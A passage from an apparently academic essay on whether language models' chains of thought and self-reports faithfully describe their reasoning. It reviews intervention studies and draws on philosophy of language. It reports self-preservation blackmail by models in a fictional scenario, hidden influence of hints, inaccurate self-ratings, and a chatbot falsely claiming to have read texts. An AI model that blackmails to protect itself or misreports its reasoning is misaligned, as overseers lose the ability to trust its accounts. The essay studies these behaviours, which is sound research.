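Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, also checked whether a model openly dealt with the inserted text. They placed flawed reasoning at the start of the chains of 12 open models, using 7,186 problems, and scored only cases in which that reasoning favoured a different answer from the model's own. A model passed if three conditions held:

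- Without the insertion, its reasoning, explanation and answer agreed, or the text justified any change of position.
- With the insertion, the same was true, including at the point where the inserted text ended and the model's own began.
- The insertion changed either the position that the model's own reasoning took or its final answer.

About half of the cases (49.7%) failed. The pass rate ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B, and from 24.2% on programming problems to 70.2% on legal ones. Most failures violated the second condition. The gpt-oss models often abandoned the inserted reasoning immediately without identifying what was wrong with it. Qwen and DeepSeek models were more likely to fail near the end, giving an explanation or answer that did not match their reasoning.

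The third condition is questionable. A model that points out the mistake and returns to its original answer fails because neither its position nor its answer has changed, even though we would want a careful reasoner to do this. The overall failure rate is therefore probably too high. The finding about unexplained changes of position is more useful, because a reader of such a chain would not learn why the model rejected an argument in it.

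Truncation has a different weakness. *CRoS* (2026) points out that cutting a chain removes information as well as reasoning, so a changed answer may only mean that the model lost a number it needed. Li, Yang and colleagues found that accuracy was 0.078 higher when they cut a chain at a step written after the model's internal answer had stabilised than when they cut it at a random step. They infer that the model no longer needed the text written after its answer stabilised. But position could explain some of the difference, because these steps tend to come late and a late cut leaves more of the chain in place.

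Almost all of this evidence comes from open models. Han and colleagues explain that some commercial systems detect and reject edits to their reasoning text. When the researchers put the flawed reasoning in an ordinary message instead, models often treated it as the user's reasoning.

### Dependence and truth

Some researchers define faithfulness as dependence alone. *LIFT* (2025) scores a step by replacing it with a counterfactual statement and measuring how much less likely the original answer becomes. With *q* for the question, *r* for the chain, *r*⁽ⁱ⁾ for the chain with step *i* replaced, and *a* for the answer:

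score = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

A high score shows that the step supports the answer, but not that it accurately describes how the model reached the answer, because a misleading argument can support an answer too. An explanation written after the answer may be entirely true, but the answer can't depend on it. Lanham and colleagues accept both possibilities, and treat dependence as evidence that rules out some kinds of unfaithfulness.

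The reasons a model reports can have little effect on what it does. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models on a fictional scenario in which models sometimes threaten to expose a man's affair, apparently to protect themselves. Their reasoning included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers removed a sentence and had the model rewrite everything after it, repeating this until no similar sentence appeared later. They then measured the change in the distribution of outcomes, which ranged from explicit blackmail to acceptance. Removing sentences about self-preservation changed the distribution only slightly, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003, while removing sentences that set out a plan changed it more.

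Macar and colleagues conclude that the sentences about survival are mostly rationalisations and that self-preservation doesn't seem to drive the blackmail. The first conclusion is better supported than the second, because removing a sentence doesn't remove a motive. If the scenario had already produced something like a concern for survival in the model's activations, that concern could shape the plan whether or not the model wrote it down. The sentence about survival would then be true but have no effect. To test the motive, one would have to change the scenario so that the model's survival was not at stake, or change the activations.

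Researchers studying emergent communication had run into a similar problem with messages between agents. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), Lowe, Foerster and colleagues distinguished *positive signalling*, where a message carries information about what its sender has observed or will do, from *positive listening*, where a message changes what its receiver does. They trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each agent's reward depended on both agents' actions. In some cases, an agent's messages revealed its next action but had no effect on the other agent. The same layers of the network produced both messages and actions, so the two could become correlated even if the other agent ignored the messages.

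In a chain of thought, the model is both sender and receiver, because it writes the text and then reads it while producing the answer. If a probe finds the same information in the activations as in the text, that is evidence of signalling. Truncating the chain or inserting errors into it tests listening, meaning whether the text affects the answer. Neither result implies the other, and a chain can pass both tests and still leave out what decided the answer.

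### Answers that bypass the text

Many edit tests treat it as a fault if the answer depends on anything besides the chain. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), for instance, defines one kind of faithfulness as whether the answer depends strictly on the written draft. A common objection is that an answer may properly depend on the question directly as well. *Project Ariadne* (2026) builds this into its notation, with the answer as a function of both question and chain:

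a = f(q, r)

Suppose an experimenter asks a model which language most people in Paris speak, and inserts a step into its reasoning claiming that everyone in France speaks Italian. A model that correctly answers "French" is unfaithful by this definition, because only the wrong answer, "Italian", is consistent with the text. The model would never have written that step itself, so we learn little from its answer about the reasoning it ordinarily writes.

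If the objection is right, answers should depend least on the chain for questions the model can answer without it. The 2023 results fit this closely. As accuracy without a chain rises from 28% to 96%, the effect of truncation falls from 0.44 to 0.02, with a small irregularity in the middle. The accuracy gained from using a chain is a much poorer predictor of dependence, since it was negligible on LogiQA, where edits had the second-largest effect. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models usually depended less on their chains. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* repeated their test on other models, and its title reflects the suspicion that a low dependence score may often mean only that the question was easy for the model.

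The objection doesn't excuse every direct influence, however. A reader doesn't need to be told that the model already knew which language people speak in Paris, but does need to know about a note that decided the answer. It therefore matters what bypasses the text. To separate the routes, let P(m, c) be the probability of answering B. Here *m* is 1 if the prompt contains the note and 0 if it doesn't, and *c* is 1 if the model wrote the chain with the note present and 0 if it wrote it without. Then

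total effect = P(1, 1) − P(0, 0)

effect through the text = P(0, 1) − P(0, 0)

direct effect = P(1, 0) − P(0, 0)

With invented values of 0.90 for P(1, 1), 0.60 for P(0, 1), 0.30 for P(1, 0) and 0.10 for P(0, 0), the total effect is 0.80. The text alone accounts for 0.50 and the direct route for 0.20. The remaining 0.10 appears only when both are present.

Macar and colleagues measured the effect through the text, one sentence at a time. They chose 40 questions on which a professor's hint made a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a certain wrong answer. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and gave the model the first sentence of the chain, then the first two, and so on, sampling 100 continuations each time.

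The hinted answer usually became more common gradually from sentence to sentence. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in chains written with the hint, so the hint may work partly by making the model less likely to reconsider. This agrees with the earlier results for whole chains. In these cases, the hint is therefore not a harmless shortcut from question to answer.

The experiment cannot measure how much influence bypassed the text. To measure that, the researchers would have to keep the hint in the prompt and supply a chain written without it. They also chose questions and chains where the hint had changed the answer without being mentioned, so the results don't show how common such cases are.

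### Replacing Texas with California

Edits to activations make it possible to test claims about steps that a model never writes down. In the Dallas experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento" when California activity from a prompt about Oakland replaced the Texas activity. A report that the model identified the state and then recalled its capital would pass this test. It implies a simple sequence:

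Dallas → Texas → Austin

The researchers had first traced which internal features contributed to the answer, and found some that seemed to represent Texas. This was only a hypothesis until the replacement tested it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) emphasise that a wrong explanation could have failed this test. If the Texas activity had been a by-product that nothing later used, the model would still have answered "Austin" after the replacement.

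An *interchange intervention* copies an internal state from one run of a network into another. Usually, a researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, replaces part of the base run's activations with the values from the source run, and observes the output. Here Dallas is the base and Oakland is the source, although Lindsey and colleagues exchanged selected features instead of a whole activation.

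The idea behind the test is *causal abstraction*. A simple model is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match its variables to parts of the network so that corresponding interventions have corresponding effects. Let H be the simple model, with a variable Z for the U.S. state, and let N be the network, with *z* for the activity matched to Z. For a base input *b* and a source input *s*, the requirement is

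N(b, with z set to its value for s) = H(b, with Z set to its value for s)

Both sides give "Sacramento" in the Dallas case. The share of input pairs on which the two sides match is an agreement score, as defined at the start of this section, with H as the report. A single pair is weak evidence, and a good test also includes pairs that should leave the answer unchanged. For example, with Houston as the source, the answer should still be "Austin".

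A successful exchange doesn't prove that the report is complete. Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas, so the two-step account describes only part of the computation. The test is also limited because they identified the features using a more readable substitute network trained to imitate the original. Šekrst and Geld accept that this weakens the test but does not invalidate it, because the changed answer came from the original model.

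Some experiments exchange activations without testing a report. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein took internal features from runs in which the prompt contained three worked solutions and inserted them into runs with the question alone. The correct answer became more likely in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but not reliably in one with 70 million. They conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful in sufficiently large models. They show that worked examples produce useful internal states, but they did not compare those states with anything the model wrote, so we can't tell from the result whether its steps were true.

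### Changing what the model reads

The hint test is the most familiar example of a change to the input. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) combines input changes with measurements of the model's internal state. The main model in the study, which has 8 billion parameters, reads news articles, answers a question about a future event and states how likely its answer is to be correct. The researchers removed one article at a time and measured changes in the stated probability, the wording of the chain of thought, and the estimate of a probe that uses the model's activations to predict whether the answer will be correct.

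Across 1,303 removals, the change in probability had a rank correlation of only 0.215 with the change in wording. The stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of these (23%), the wording changed no more than it does between repeated runs of the same prompt. The probe followed the stated probability more closely, with a correlation of 0.565 across these cases and 489 others in which the researchers inserted a fabricated article. The probe and the stated probability moved in the same direction 84% of the time.

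The comparison favours the probe, which estimates almost the same quantity as the stated probability. The wording measure counts shared words and character sequences, so a chain that replaced "likely" with "unlikely" could look almost unchanged. Some of the probability shifts may also be chance, since each is based on averages of three responses. The 23% is therefore not a rate of false reports. But the probe also moved in those 107 cases, usually in the right direction, so someone who compared only the texts would miss real changes in the model's state.

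The model acknowledged the fabricated articles much more often. It adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. This may reflect the difference in method as much as a difference in honesty, because here another language model judged whether the chain cited the article, which is a less demanding test than measuring how the wording changed.

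Sarfati and colleagues also tested a larger version of the forecaster with its reasoning section left empty. On 67% of the test questions, it gave the same answer it most often reached with reasoning, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Editing the reasoning would therefore have been unlikely to change the answer to many of these questions.

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested a change that should have had no effect. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. With each action, the model rated its own state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). It could also use a tool that supposedly cleared its internal caches and returned it to a neutral state, but did nothing to the task. Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points immediately after a model used this tool.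 A tool that only checked the system's status lowered them by 0 to 0.57 points, depending on the model.

Szeider proposes that a faithful report should stay the same when only the framing changes. This experiment kept the task fixed, but the ratings were about strain, and the tool's description might have changed the model's internal state. If it did, a lower rating would be accurate. Szeider compares this with a patient who takes a sugar pill and truthfully reports less pain, and accepts that behaviour alone cannot settle which interpretation is right.

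In a more telling condition, Szeider instructed the models to base their ratings only on whether their submissions were succeeding, and to ignore the tool's language. A change in internal strain could therefore no longer justify a lower rating. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell, by an estimated 2.41 and 1.12 points, although one unusual run makes Gemini's figure uncertain. Claude never used the tool in this condition, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison. At least two models therefore gave inaccurate ratings of their submissions' success.

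### What an edit can miss

An edit may have little effect because it is unnatural. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or alternative options. Handwritten sentences, and sentences from other chains of thought, changed the outcome only slightly. They then let the model write many possible sentences at the same point and chose ones with the intended meaning. These resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail. The nearby text showed no reaction to about a quarter of the handwritten insertions, compared with 11.4% of the resampled ones.

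A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a reason doesn't matter. However, the resampled sentences may overstate the effect, because a sentence of doubt that the model writes itself may also begin a different plan. Editing activations raises the same problem. The California activity came from a real run, so it is more natural than an arbitrary vector, but the network would not normally combine it with a prompt about Dallas.

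A test can also miss a real cause because something else takes its place. Chen, Plaat and van Stein mention backup circuits, parts of a network that compensate when another part stops working. Similarly, an idea removed from a chain of thought can return a few sentences later, which is why Macar and colleagues kept resampling. Repeated facts caused the same problem in the sentence-guessing test by Levy and colleagues. Removing the note could also change nothing if the facts were enough to lead the model to B, even in a run where the model had simply followed the note.

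The opposite error is to accept a wrong description because its prediction comes true. Suppose the activity taken from the Oakland prompt represented only a tendency to say "Sacramento", not California. Inserting it would still change "Austin" to "Sacramento". To tell the two descriptions apart, a researcher could insert the same activity while asking for the nickname of the state containing Dallas. If the activity represents California, the model should answer "the Golden State".

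Finding a question that separates the possibilities isn't always so easy. Šekrst and Geld discuss an internal state that seems to represent a model's belief that it is being tested. When researchers made the prompts more realistic, the measure of this belief fell as expected. But it would also have fallen if the state represented only how artificial a prompt looks. This example comes from English descriptions of activations, which a later section examines, including experiments that edit a description to change the model's behaviour.

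## What the words of a report mean, and when the standards disagree

All three standards require an evaluator to interpret the report first. The evaluator needs to know what the report claims to check it against the model, how readers understand it to find out which beliefs it produces, and what it implies to run an intervention test. Reports 1 and 4 about the note are easy to interpret, since one gives the note as the reason for the answer and the other denies its influence. Report 2 is harder because its two sentences are true but together suggest something false, and Report 3 is harder because it contains a phrase with a private meaning. Philosophers of language studied both problems long before language models existed.

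### What a sentence says

Gottlob Frege, in *On Sense and Reference* (1892), distinguished the thing an expression refers to from the way the expression presents it, which he called its sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but someone can understand both phrases without knowing that they refer to the same planet. For Frege, the sense of a whole sentence is a thought, which can be true or false. Many later philosophers describe what a sentence says by its truth conditions, the circumstances in which it would be true.

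Content-matching depends on truth conditions. Report 4 is true if the note had no influence on the answer, so the evaluator checks whether it had any. But Frege's distinction also shows why checking truth may not be enough. Suppose researchers call the activation that registers the note "K", and the model writes "K decided my answer." This names the same cause as Report 1 and is just as true, but a reader who has never heard of K learns nothing about the note. An evaluator could require reports to describe causes in terms that readers understand, but then the standard would depend on readers as well as on the text and the model.

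Robert Stalnaker connected truth conditions with what listeners take for granted. At any point in a conversation, some possibilities are still open, and he called these the context set. His central rule, quoted in Sider's *Stalnaker on Assertion*, is that an assertion removes every possibility incompatible with what the speaker said, unless someone objects. If the open possibilities are that the note decided the answer and that the facts did, Report 1 removes the possibility that the facts did, and Report 4 removes the true possibility, that the note did. Report 2 removes neither, because a note can name B and B can fit the facts whether the note or the facts decided the answer.

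The same rule works with probabilities. Let ⟦u⟧(s) be 1 if report *u* is true in situation *s* and 0 if it is false. Then

L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) ⟦u⟧(s)

where "∝" means "is proportional to". *Assertion and Belief* calls someone who updates in this way a literal listener. Starting from a probability of 0.5 that the note decided the answer, a literal listener moves to 1 after Report 1 and to 0 after Report 4, but stays at 0.5 after Report 2.

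Readers rarely stop at the literal content of a sentence. Another of Stalnaker's principles is that an assertion should be true in some of the open possibilities but not all of them. When the literal content breaks this principle, people tend to look for something else the speaker might have meant. A reader who already knew about the note, and knew that B fits the facts, would have this reason to look for a further message in Report 2.

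Stalnaker's account favours belief-matching, because it explains an assertion by its effect on the audience. However, people can share an assumption without believing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion*, a claim becomes a shared assumption once the participants accept it, and Stalnaker later described a listener who lets a false assumption pass to avoid interrupting. A user who replies "fine, go on" to Report 2 may have done the same. The conversation alone would not show whether the user believed the report, but a prediction test might.

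### True sentences that mislead

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) explains how listeners find these further messages. People normally expect one another to give as much information as the conversation requires, to say only what they believe and have evidence for, and to be relevant and clear. In one of Grice's examples, a teacher writes a reference for a student who has applied for a philosophy job. The teacher praises the student's English and regular attendance and writes nothing else. The teacher must know that the employer wants to hear about philosophy, so the employer concludes that the student is no good at it. Grice called such an unstated message an *implicature*.

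A reader who asks the model how it reached its answer can interpret Report 2 in the same way:

1. The model wrote that B fits the facts.
2. This would be irrelevant to the question unless the fit had something to do with the answer.
3. If the note had been the reason, a cooperative speaker would have said so.
4. Therefore the facts were the reason.

One of Grice's tests confirms that the report implies this conclusion without stating it. A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, and the model could have added "but I chose B because of the note". That would be strange after the other two sentences, but it would not contradict either. Grice also noted that an implicature can be false when the words that carry it are true, and that a speaker who quietly ignores one of these expectations may mislead. The teacher, by contrast, expects the employer to notice what is missing.

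Jennifer Saul's book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) is about this difference. In one of her cases, a dying woman asks a doctor whether her son is well. The doctor knows that he was well the day before but has since died, and replies that he was well yesterday. For Saul, lying requires, roughly, saying something one believes to be false while vouching for it, so the doctor misleads the woman without lying. She argues that misleading is not, in general, morally better than lying.

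An evaluator who counts only false sentences would pass both the doctor's answer and Report 2. Checking for missing causes catches Report 2 but misses part of what is wrong with it. Suppose a shorter report said only "There is a note that names B." It leaves out the same cause, but by Grice's reasoning a reader would infer that the note did matter, since the model would otherwise have no reason to mention it. Both reports would get the same mark for completeness, even though the shorter one leads the reader to the truth and Report 2 leads the reader away from it. This is probably the best argument for measuring beliefs as well as checking claims.

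Measuring only beliefs has the opposite problem, because people infer many things from a sentence that it doesn't mean. Hearing that Jones is an athlete may make someone believe that Jones is tall, but "athlete" does not mean "tall". Grice used this example in *Meaning* (1957) against theories that define the meaning of words by their tendency to produce certain attitudes. The example also applies to the posterior in *Translating Neuralese*. If all the athletes in the data were tall and all the tall people were athletes, "athlete" and "tall" would produce the same posterior and count as perfect translations of each other.

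Grice proposed that a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends it to produce a belief and intends the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce that belief. A photograph of a man's wife with another man would make the husband suspicious even if he found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene would make him suspicious only if he thought the person who drew it was trying to tell him something. By this definition, only the drawing means that something happened between them.

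### Two readers of Report 2

With a prior of 0.5 that the note caused the answer, Bayes' rule gives

P(note | report) = p(report | note) / [p(report | note) + p(report | facts)]

A reader who interprets Report 2 as Grice would expect might think a model is four times as likely to write it when the note did not matter as when it did. This reader's probability for the true cause falls to 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, and the inaccuracy of the belief, measured as before, rises from 0.69 to 1.61 nats.

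Another reader has studied this model and learned that it writes such reports mainly when the note did matter. If the ratio is 4 to 1, the same words raise this reader's probability for the true cause to 0.8, and the inaccuracy falls to 0.22 nats. Both readers have applied Bayes' rule correctly, but they disagree about when this model would write these words.

The second reader uses the report much as a doctor uses a symptom. Grice used similar examples to separate two senses of "mean". In the natural sense, spots mean measles only if the patient has measles. In the other sense, a person uses a sign to tell people something. For example, three rings of the bell on a bus mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor is mistaken and it isn't. For the second reader, Report 2 is an imperfect natural sign of the note's influence, and what its sentences say hardly matters. A row of random characters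 would be equally good evidence if the model produced it four times as often when the note had decided the answer as when it had not.

This is awkward for belief-matching with an ideal listener, because a text can pass without saying anything true, or anything at all. It also means a true report can be nearly uninformative. With a prior of 0.5 and the rates given earlier, a report from the trained Qwen3-8B model of Karvonen and colleagues that a user's opinion influenced it raises the probability of that influence only to 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.82), or about 0.51. The same report from their larger model would raise it to about 0.66.

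### Finding out what the words mean

Whether Report 3 is faithful depends first on what its words mean. "Compare the dates" is used one way in English and another way in the model's chains of thought, and the words alone don't determine which use counts.

David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), explained how signs acquire meaning with the story of the lanterns that warned Paul Revere of a British attack. One lantern meant that the soldiers were coming by land, and two meant by sea. The opposite code would have worked equally well, as long as the sexton who hung the lanterns and Revere both used it. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it and prefer to follow it if others do. In the model's chain, the earlier steps correspond to the sexton and the later steps to Revere. The code works because "compare the dates" is used in matching ways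 across the steps, but a person who reads it as English misreads it, like someone on the shore who has the two signals reversed.

Whether a report is true therefore depends on a convention, and content-matching can't begin until someone has chosen one. Lewis's account also explains why the fact that two parts of a system communicate successfully doesn't show that outsiders will understand their messages. A later section describes a proof that, similarly, a test that only rebuilds an activation from its description doesn't show that outsiders will understand the description.

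An evaluator trying to work out the private convention from scratch may face a problem that W. V. Quine described in *Word and Object* (1960). Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", because all three are present on the same occasions. Quine argued that different translation manuals could fit everything the speakers do and still conflict.

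"Compare the dates" has similar rival translations. It might mean "the note names B", "someone has suggested an answer" or "stop looking for alternatives". Notes that name option D would help separate the first two, and inserting the phrase into chains for questions without notes might reveal the third. Researchers can also look at the model's activations, which gives them more evidence than Quine's linguist had, but activations need interpretation too, as the two descriptions of the California activity showed. If some ambiguity always remains, content-matching may not have a single right answer for every report. Belief-matching is less vulnerable to this problem because two translations that lead a reader to the same expectations in every situation are equally good for that reader.

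Donald Davidson was more optimistic about interpreting an unknown speaker. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), he observed that a person accepts a sentence partly because of what it means and partly because of what the person believes. An interpreter who knows neither must make an assumption about one of them. Davidson assumed that speakers are mostly right about the world, at least by the interpreter's own standards. The interpreter then looks for truth conditions that make most of the sentences a speaker accepts true. Philosophers call this the principle of charity.

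Charity gives content-matching the truth conditions it needs, but it could also make the standard useless, because an evaluator who is free to reinterpret every report as true will never find an unfaithful one. Claude's claim that it carried the 1 would become true if we decided that, for Claude, "carry the 1" refers to its two parallel paths. The evaluator can avoid this by establishing what the words mean from other texts and keeping that interpretation when judging the report. If Claude uses "carry the 1" in the ordinary way when it explains addition to a pupil, its account of its own addition is false. Report 3 is different because the evidence for its private meaning comes from the model's other chains of thought.

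### Scoring the four reports

The scores below need a few more invented numbers. Both readers know about the note and start from a probability of 0.5 that it caused the answer. The first one takes the words at face value:

- Report 1 seems nine times as likely if the note caused the answer.
- Report 4 seems nine times as likely if it did not.
- Report 3, a remark about dates, seems equally likely either way.

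The second reader knows the model's habits:

- The model makes admissions like Report 1 almost indiscriminately, at the rates found for Qwen3-8B.
- It uses the private phrase in Report 3 four times as often when the note caused the answer.
- It makes denials like Report 4 equally often in both cases.

For Report 2, the two readers use the ratios given earlier. The table also assumes that the model compared no dates. The belief columns give the probability of the true cause and, in brackets, the inaccuracy in nats.

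| Report | Content-matching | Belief, words at face value | Belief, model's habits known | Intervention test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the note is the reason | True, cause included | 0.90 (0.11) | 0.51 (0.68) | Passes |
| 2: there is a note, and B fits the facts | True, cause missing | 0.20 (1.61) | 0.80 (0.22) | No verdict on the literal words; fails on what they suggest |
| 3: "compare the dates", read as English | False | 0.50 (0.69) | Does not apply | Fails, because a synonym changes the answer |
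| 3: "compare the dates", read in the private code | True, cause missing | Does not apply | 0.80 (0.22) | Passes, because the wording should matter |
| 4: the note had no influence | False | 0.10 (2.30) | 0.50 (0.69) | Fails |

For a reader who takes the words at face value, the order is roughly as expected, with Report 1 best and Report 4 worst. But Report 1, though true and complete, is less useful than Report 2 to a reader who knows this model's habits, and hardly better than the false Report 4. Report 3 is incomplete even when read in the private code. It states that the note names B, as does the first sentence of Report 2, but omits that the note determined the answer.

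Once we fix a convention for what a report's words mean, the content-matching verdict is the same for every reader, but the belief-matching score depends on who reads the report. An intervention test is closer to content-matching in this respect, although an evaluator who counts what the report implies without stating must already consider how a reader would understand it.

When the two standards disagree, as they do over Report 2, the model's developers could add a sentence to the report about the note's influence, or they could tell readers what such reports usually indicate. The added sentence would work for any reader of English, while the explanation would work only for readers who receive it, and only until the model's habits change.

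### Meaning without intentions

All this assumes that a model's sentences mean something. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe a conflict between three claims, each of which has some support:

1. Chatbot text has meaning.
2. Text has meaning only if its producer has communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

The second claim comes from the tradition that Grice began. He hoped to explain what words mean in general by what people mean when they use them. Other philosophers hold that intention determines even which word a speaker has used. On their view, "racket" is the word for a noise or the word for sports equipment depending on which one the speaker intended.

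Stone and Stojnić support the third claim by describing how developers train chatbots. Training rewards text that human raters are likely to prefer, which doesn't guarantee a higher reward for expressing one proposition rather than another. A communicative intention in Grice's sense would also have to target the current user's beliefs, which are different from the raters' preferences.

Emily Bender and colleagues (2021) reject the first claim. They argue that the meaning readers find in machine text is an illusion produced by their own habit of interpreting language. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) reject the third and regard ChatGPT as a full linguistic and cognitive agent. Stone and Stojnić object that this leaves open what ChatGPT's communicative intentions could be, given what we know about how it works. They instead reject the second claim, using evidence about people. Someone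 who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by mistake, has said something false, because "rats" keeps its usual meaning even though the speaker did not intend to use the word.

Stone and Stojnić hold that a sentence has meaning if the process that produced it selected words with the right history in a linguistic community. They compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves although the program doesn't intend to follow the rules. This seems right for ordinary text, and slips of the tongue are hard to explain otherwise. It is less clear how the view applies to Report 3. Stone and Stojnić say that a person who names a pet aardvark Napoleon has created a new word with an old spelling. "Compare the dates" might likewise be a new expression, but it is uncertain whether training alone can create one.

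Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, defends a more sceptical position about assertion, in the narrow sense of passing on knowledge by giving one's word. On this account, cooperative speakers respect their listeners by giving proper weight to what they want to know, and in a joint activity, anyone who receives this respect owes it in return. But nobody wrongs a chatbot by closing the window in the middle of its answer. We therefore owe it no such respect, which means that it has none for us and can't make assertions. Almotahari also argues that a system which cannot regulate its assertions in this way does not understand what it is for an English sentence to be true, and asks how it could then know what such a sentence means.

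The weak step in Almotahari's argument is the inference from what we owe a chatbot to what it can do. Almotahari suggests that we owe this respect only to beings that disrespect can harm. But a system that can't be harmed this way might still reliably take a listener's question into account and give a relevant and true answer. Almotahari would reply that this disposition is not respect, because respect creates an obligation to return it. That may be a good reason not to call the system's answers assertions, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a report is informative and true only needs the system to have the disposition.

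Belief-matching depends least on how this debate is resolved, because spots and photographs change people's beliefs without anyone intending to communicate. Content-matching and intervention tests that start from a report's content both require sentences with truth conditions. Stone and Stojnić describe a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose among her essays. It wrote that it was reading "every word", although it had not retrieved the texts. On their account, this is simply a false statement. Someone who agrees with Bender and colleagues could say instead that the text would be false if a person had written it in English. Stone and Stojnić find this phrasing cumbersome, but it leads to the same verdict on the report.

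Intentions matter more when people call a report a lie. Saul's definition requires a liar to believe that what they say is false, so Report 4 is a lie only if the model has beliefs and believes that the note influenced it. The report can be unfaithful even if neither is true. Implicatures are an intermediate case. Grice's reasoning assumes a cooperative speaker, so if models don't cooperate, the reader of Report 2 has no good reason to infer that the facts decided the answer. But most readers will probably infer this anyway, and a test of their beliefs will detect it.

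### Models as speakers and listeners

Some sentences can't sensibly be asserted, even when nothing is wrong with what they say or suggest. In G. E. Moore's paradox, both halves of "It is raining, but I don't believe it" could be true. A model might similarly write "The note decided my answer, but I don't believe that it did." If the note did decide the answer and the model is mistaken about itself, nothing in this report is false by the content-matching standard, though a reader would hardly know how to interpret it.

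*Assertion and Belief*, from October 2026, tested how 12 models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 with public weights, deal with such sentences. For 200 everyday propositions, the models judged whether a Moore sentence made sense when a character called Robin said it. Overall, they accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do.

The researchers then changed the situation so that Robin read the first half aloud from a worksheet and added a comment. This raised acceptance of the sentence by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and 40 when they did not. Acceptance of an ordinary sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. The models evidently distinguished asserting something from merely saying it. Evaluators of chains of thought need to make the same distinction, because "The answer is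 C" may be a claim in one chain and, in another, only a suggestion that the model goes on to check.

In another part of the study, the models rated what Robin would say in 12 situations. In one of them, Robin has evidence that something is true but believes it is false, like a visitor who has seen the inspection results for a glass walkway and still thinks it is unsafe. Nearly all the models predicted that Robin would deny that it is true. In general, models from three of the four families predicted that speakers would say what they believe, even when their evidence contradicts it.

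The models also rated which situation Robin might be in, given that Robin had said each sentence, and these ratings produced the speaker-listener mismatch mentioned earlier. Many models rated Moore's sentence as something a person like the visitor could have said, although their speaker ratings had not predicted that such a person would say it. Without reasoning, the models in each family accepted between 2% and 34% of the situations that their own speaker ratings ruled out, and with reasoning they accepted between 27% and 58%.

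The researchers conclude that the models recall a rule about Moore's paradox instead of working out what the speaker must believe. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning texts. This suggests recall, but the researchers warn that such texts may not be faithful to how the models reached their judgements, and that larger commercial models may behave differently.

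A model that judges reports might therefore recognise that a report sounds odd or evasive and still misjudge what produced it. The study doesn't show whether models would do better if told the speaker's habits, as with the 4-to-1 ratio for Report 2. Its questions were also only about a fictional person, so the results don't show whether models follow the same belief norm when they describe their own reasoning.

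## English descriptions of activations as a test of all three standards

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in English, and researchers can judge its descriptions by all three standards. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained these autoencoders with a score that resembles belief-matching. They also checked whether some of the claims in the descriptions were true, and edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change. A description can get a very high training score and still mislead the reader.

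### From activation to English and back

The *verbaliser* is the copy of the model that writes the description, and the *reconstructor* is the copy that rebuilds the activation from it.

1. The researchers record the model's activation *h* at one position in a text and at one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the network.
2. They insert *h* into the verbaliser's prompt, where the vector for a word would normally go. The verbaliser then writes a description *z*, made up of a few short snippets.
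3. The reconstructor reads *z*. It has only the layers up to the one that *h* came from, and a final linear step converts its last activation into an estimate of *h*, written R(z).

Training minimises the average squared distance between the activation and the estimate:

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a text that brings the reconstructor closer to *h*. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

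FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A system that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Scores were about 0.3 to 0.4 before this joint training and 0.6 to 0.8 after it. At 0.7, the remaining error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. The researchers now prevent this with a warm start and a penalty. For the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages of text and lists the information a language model would need to predict the next word. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. During joint training, the penalty grows as the verbaliser's word choices move away from what it learned in the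 warm start.

### A listener trained with the speaker

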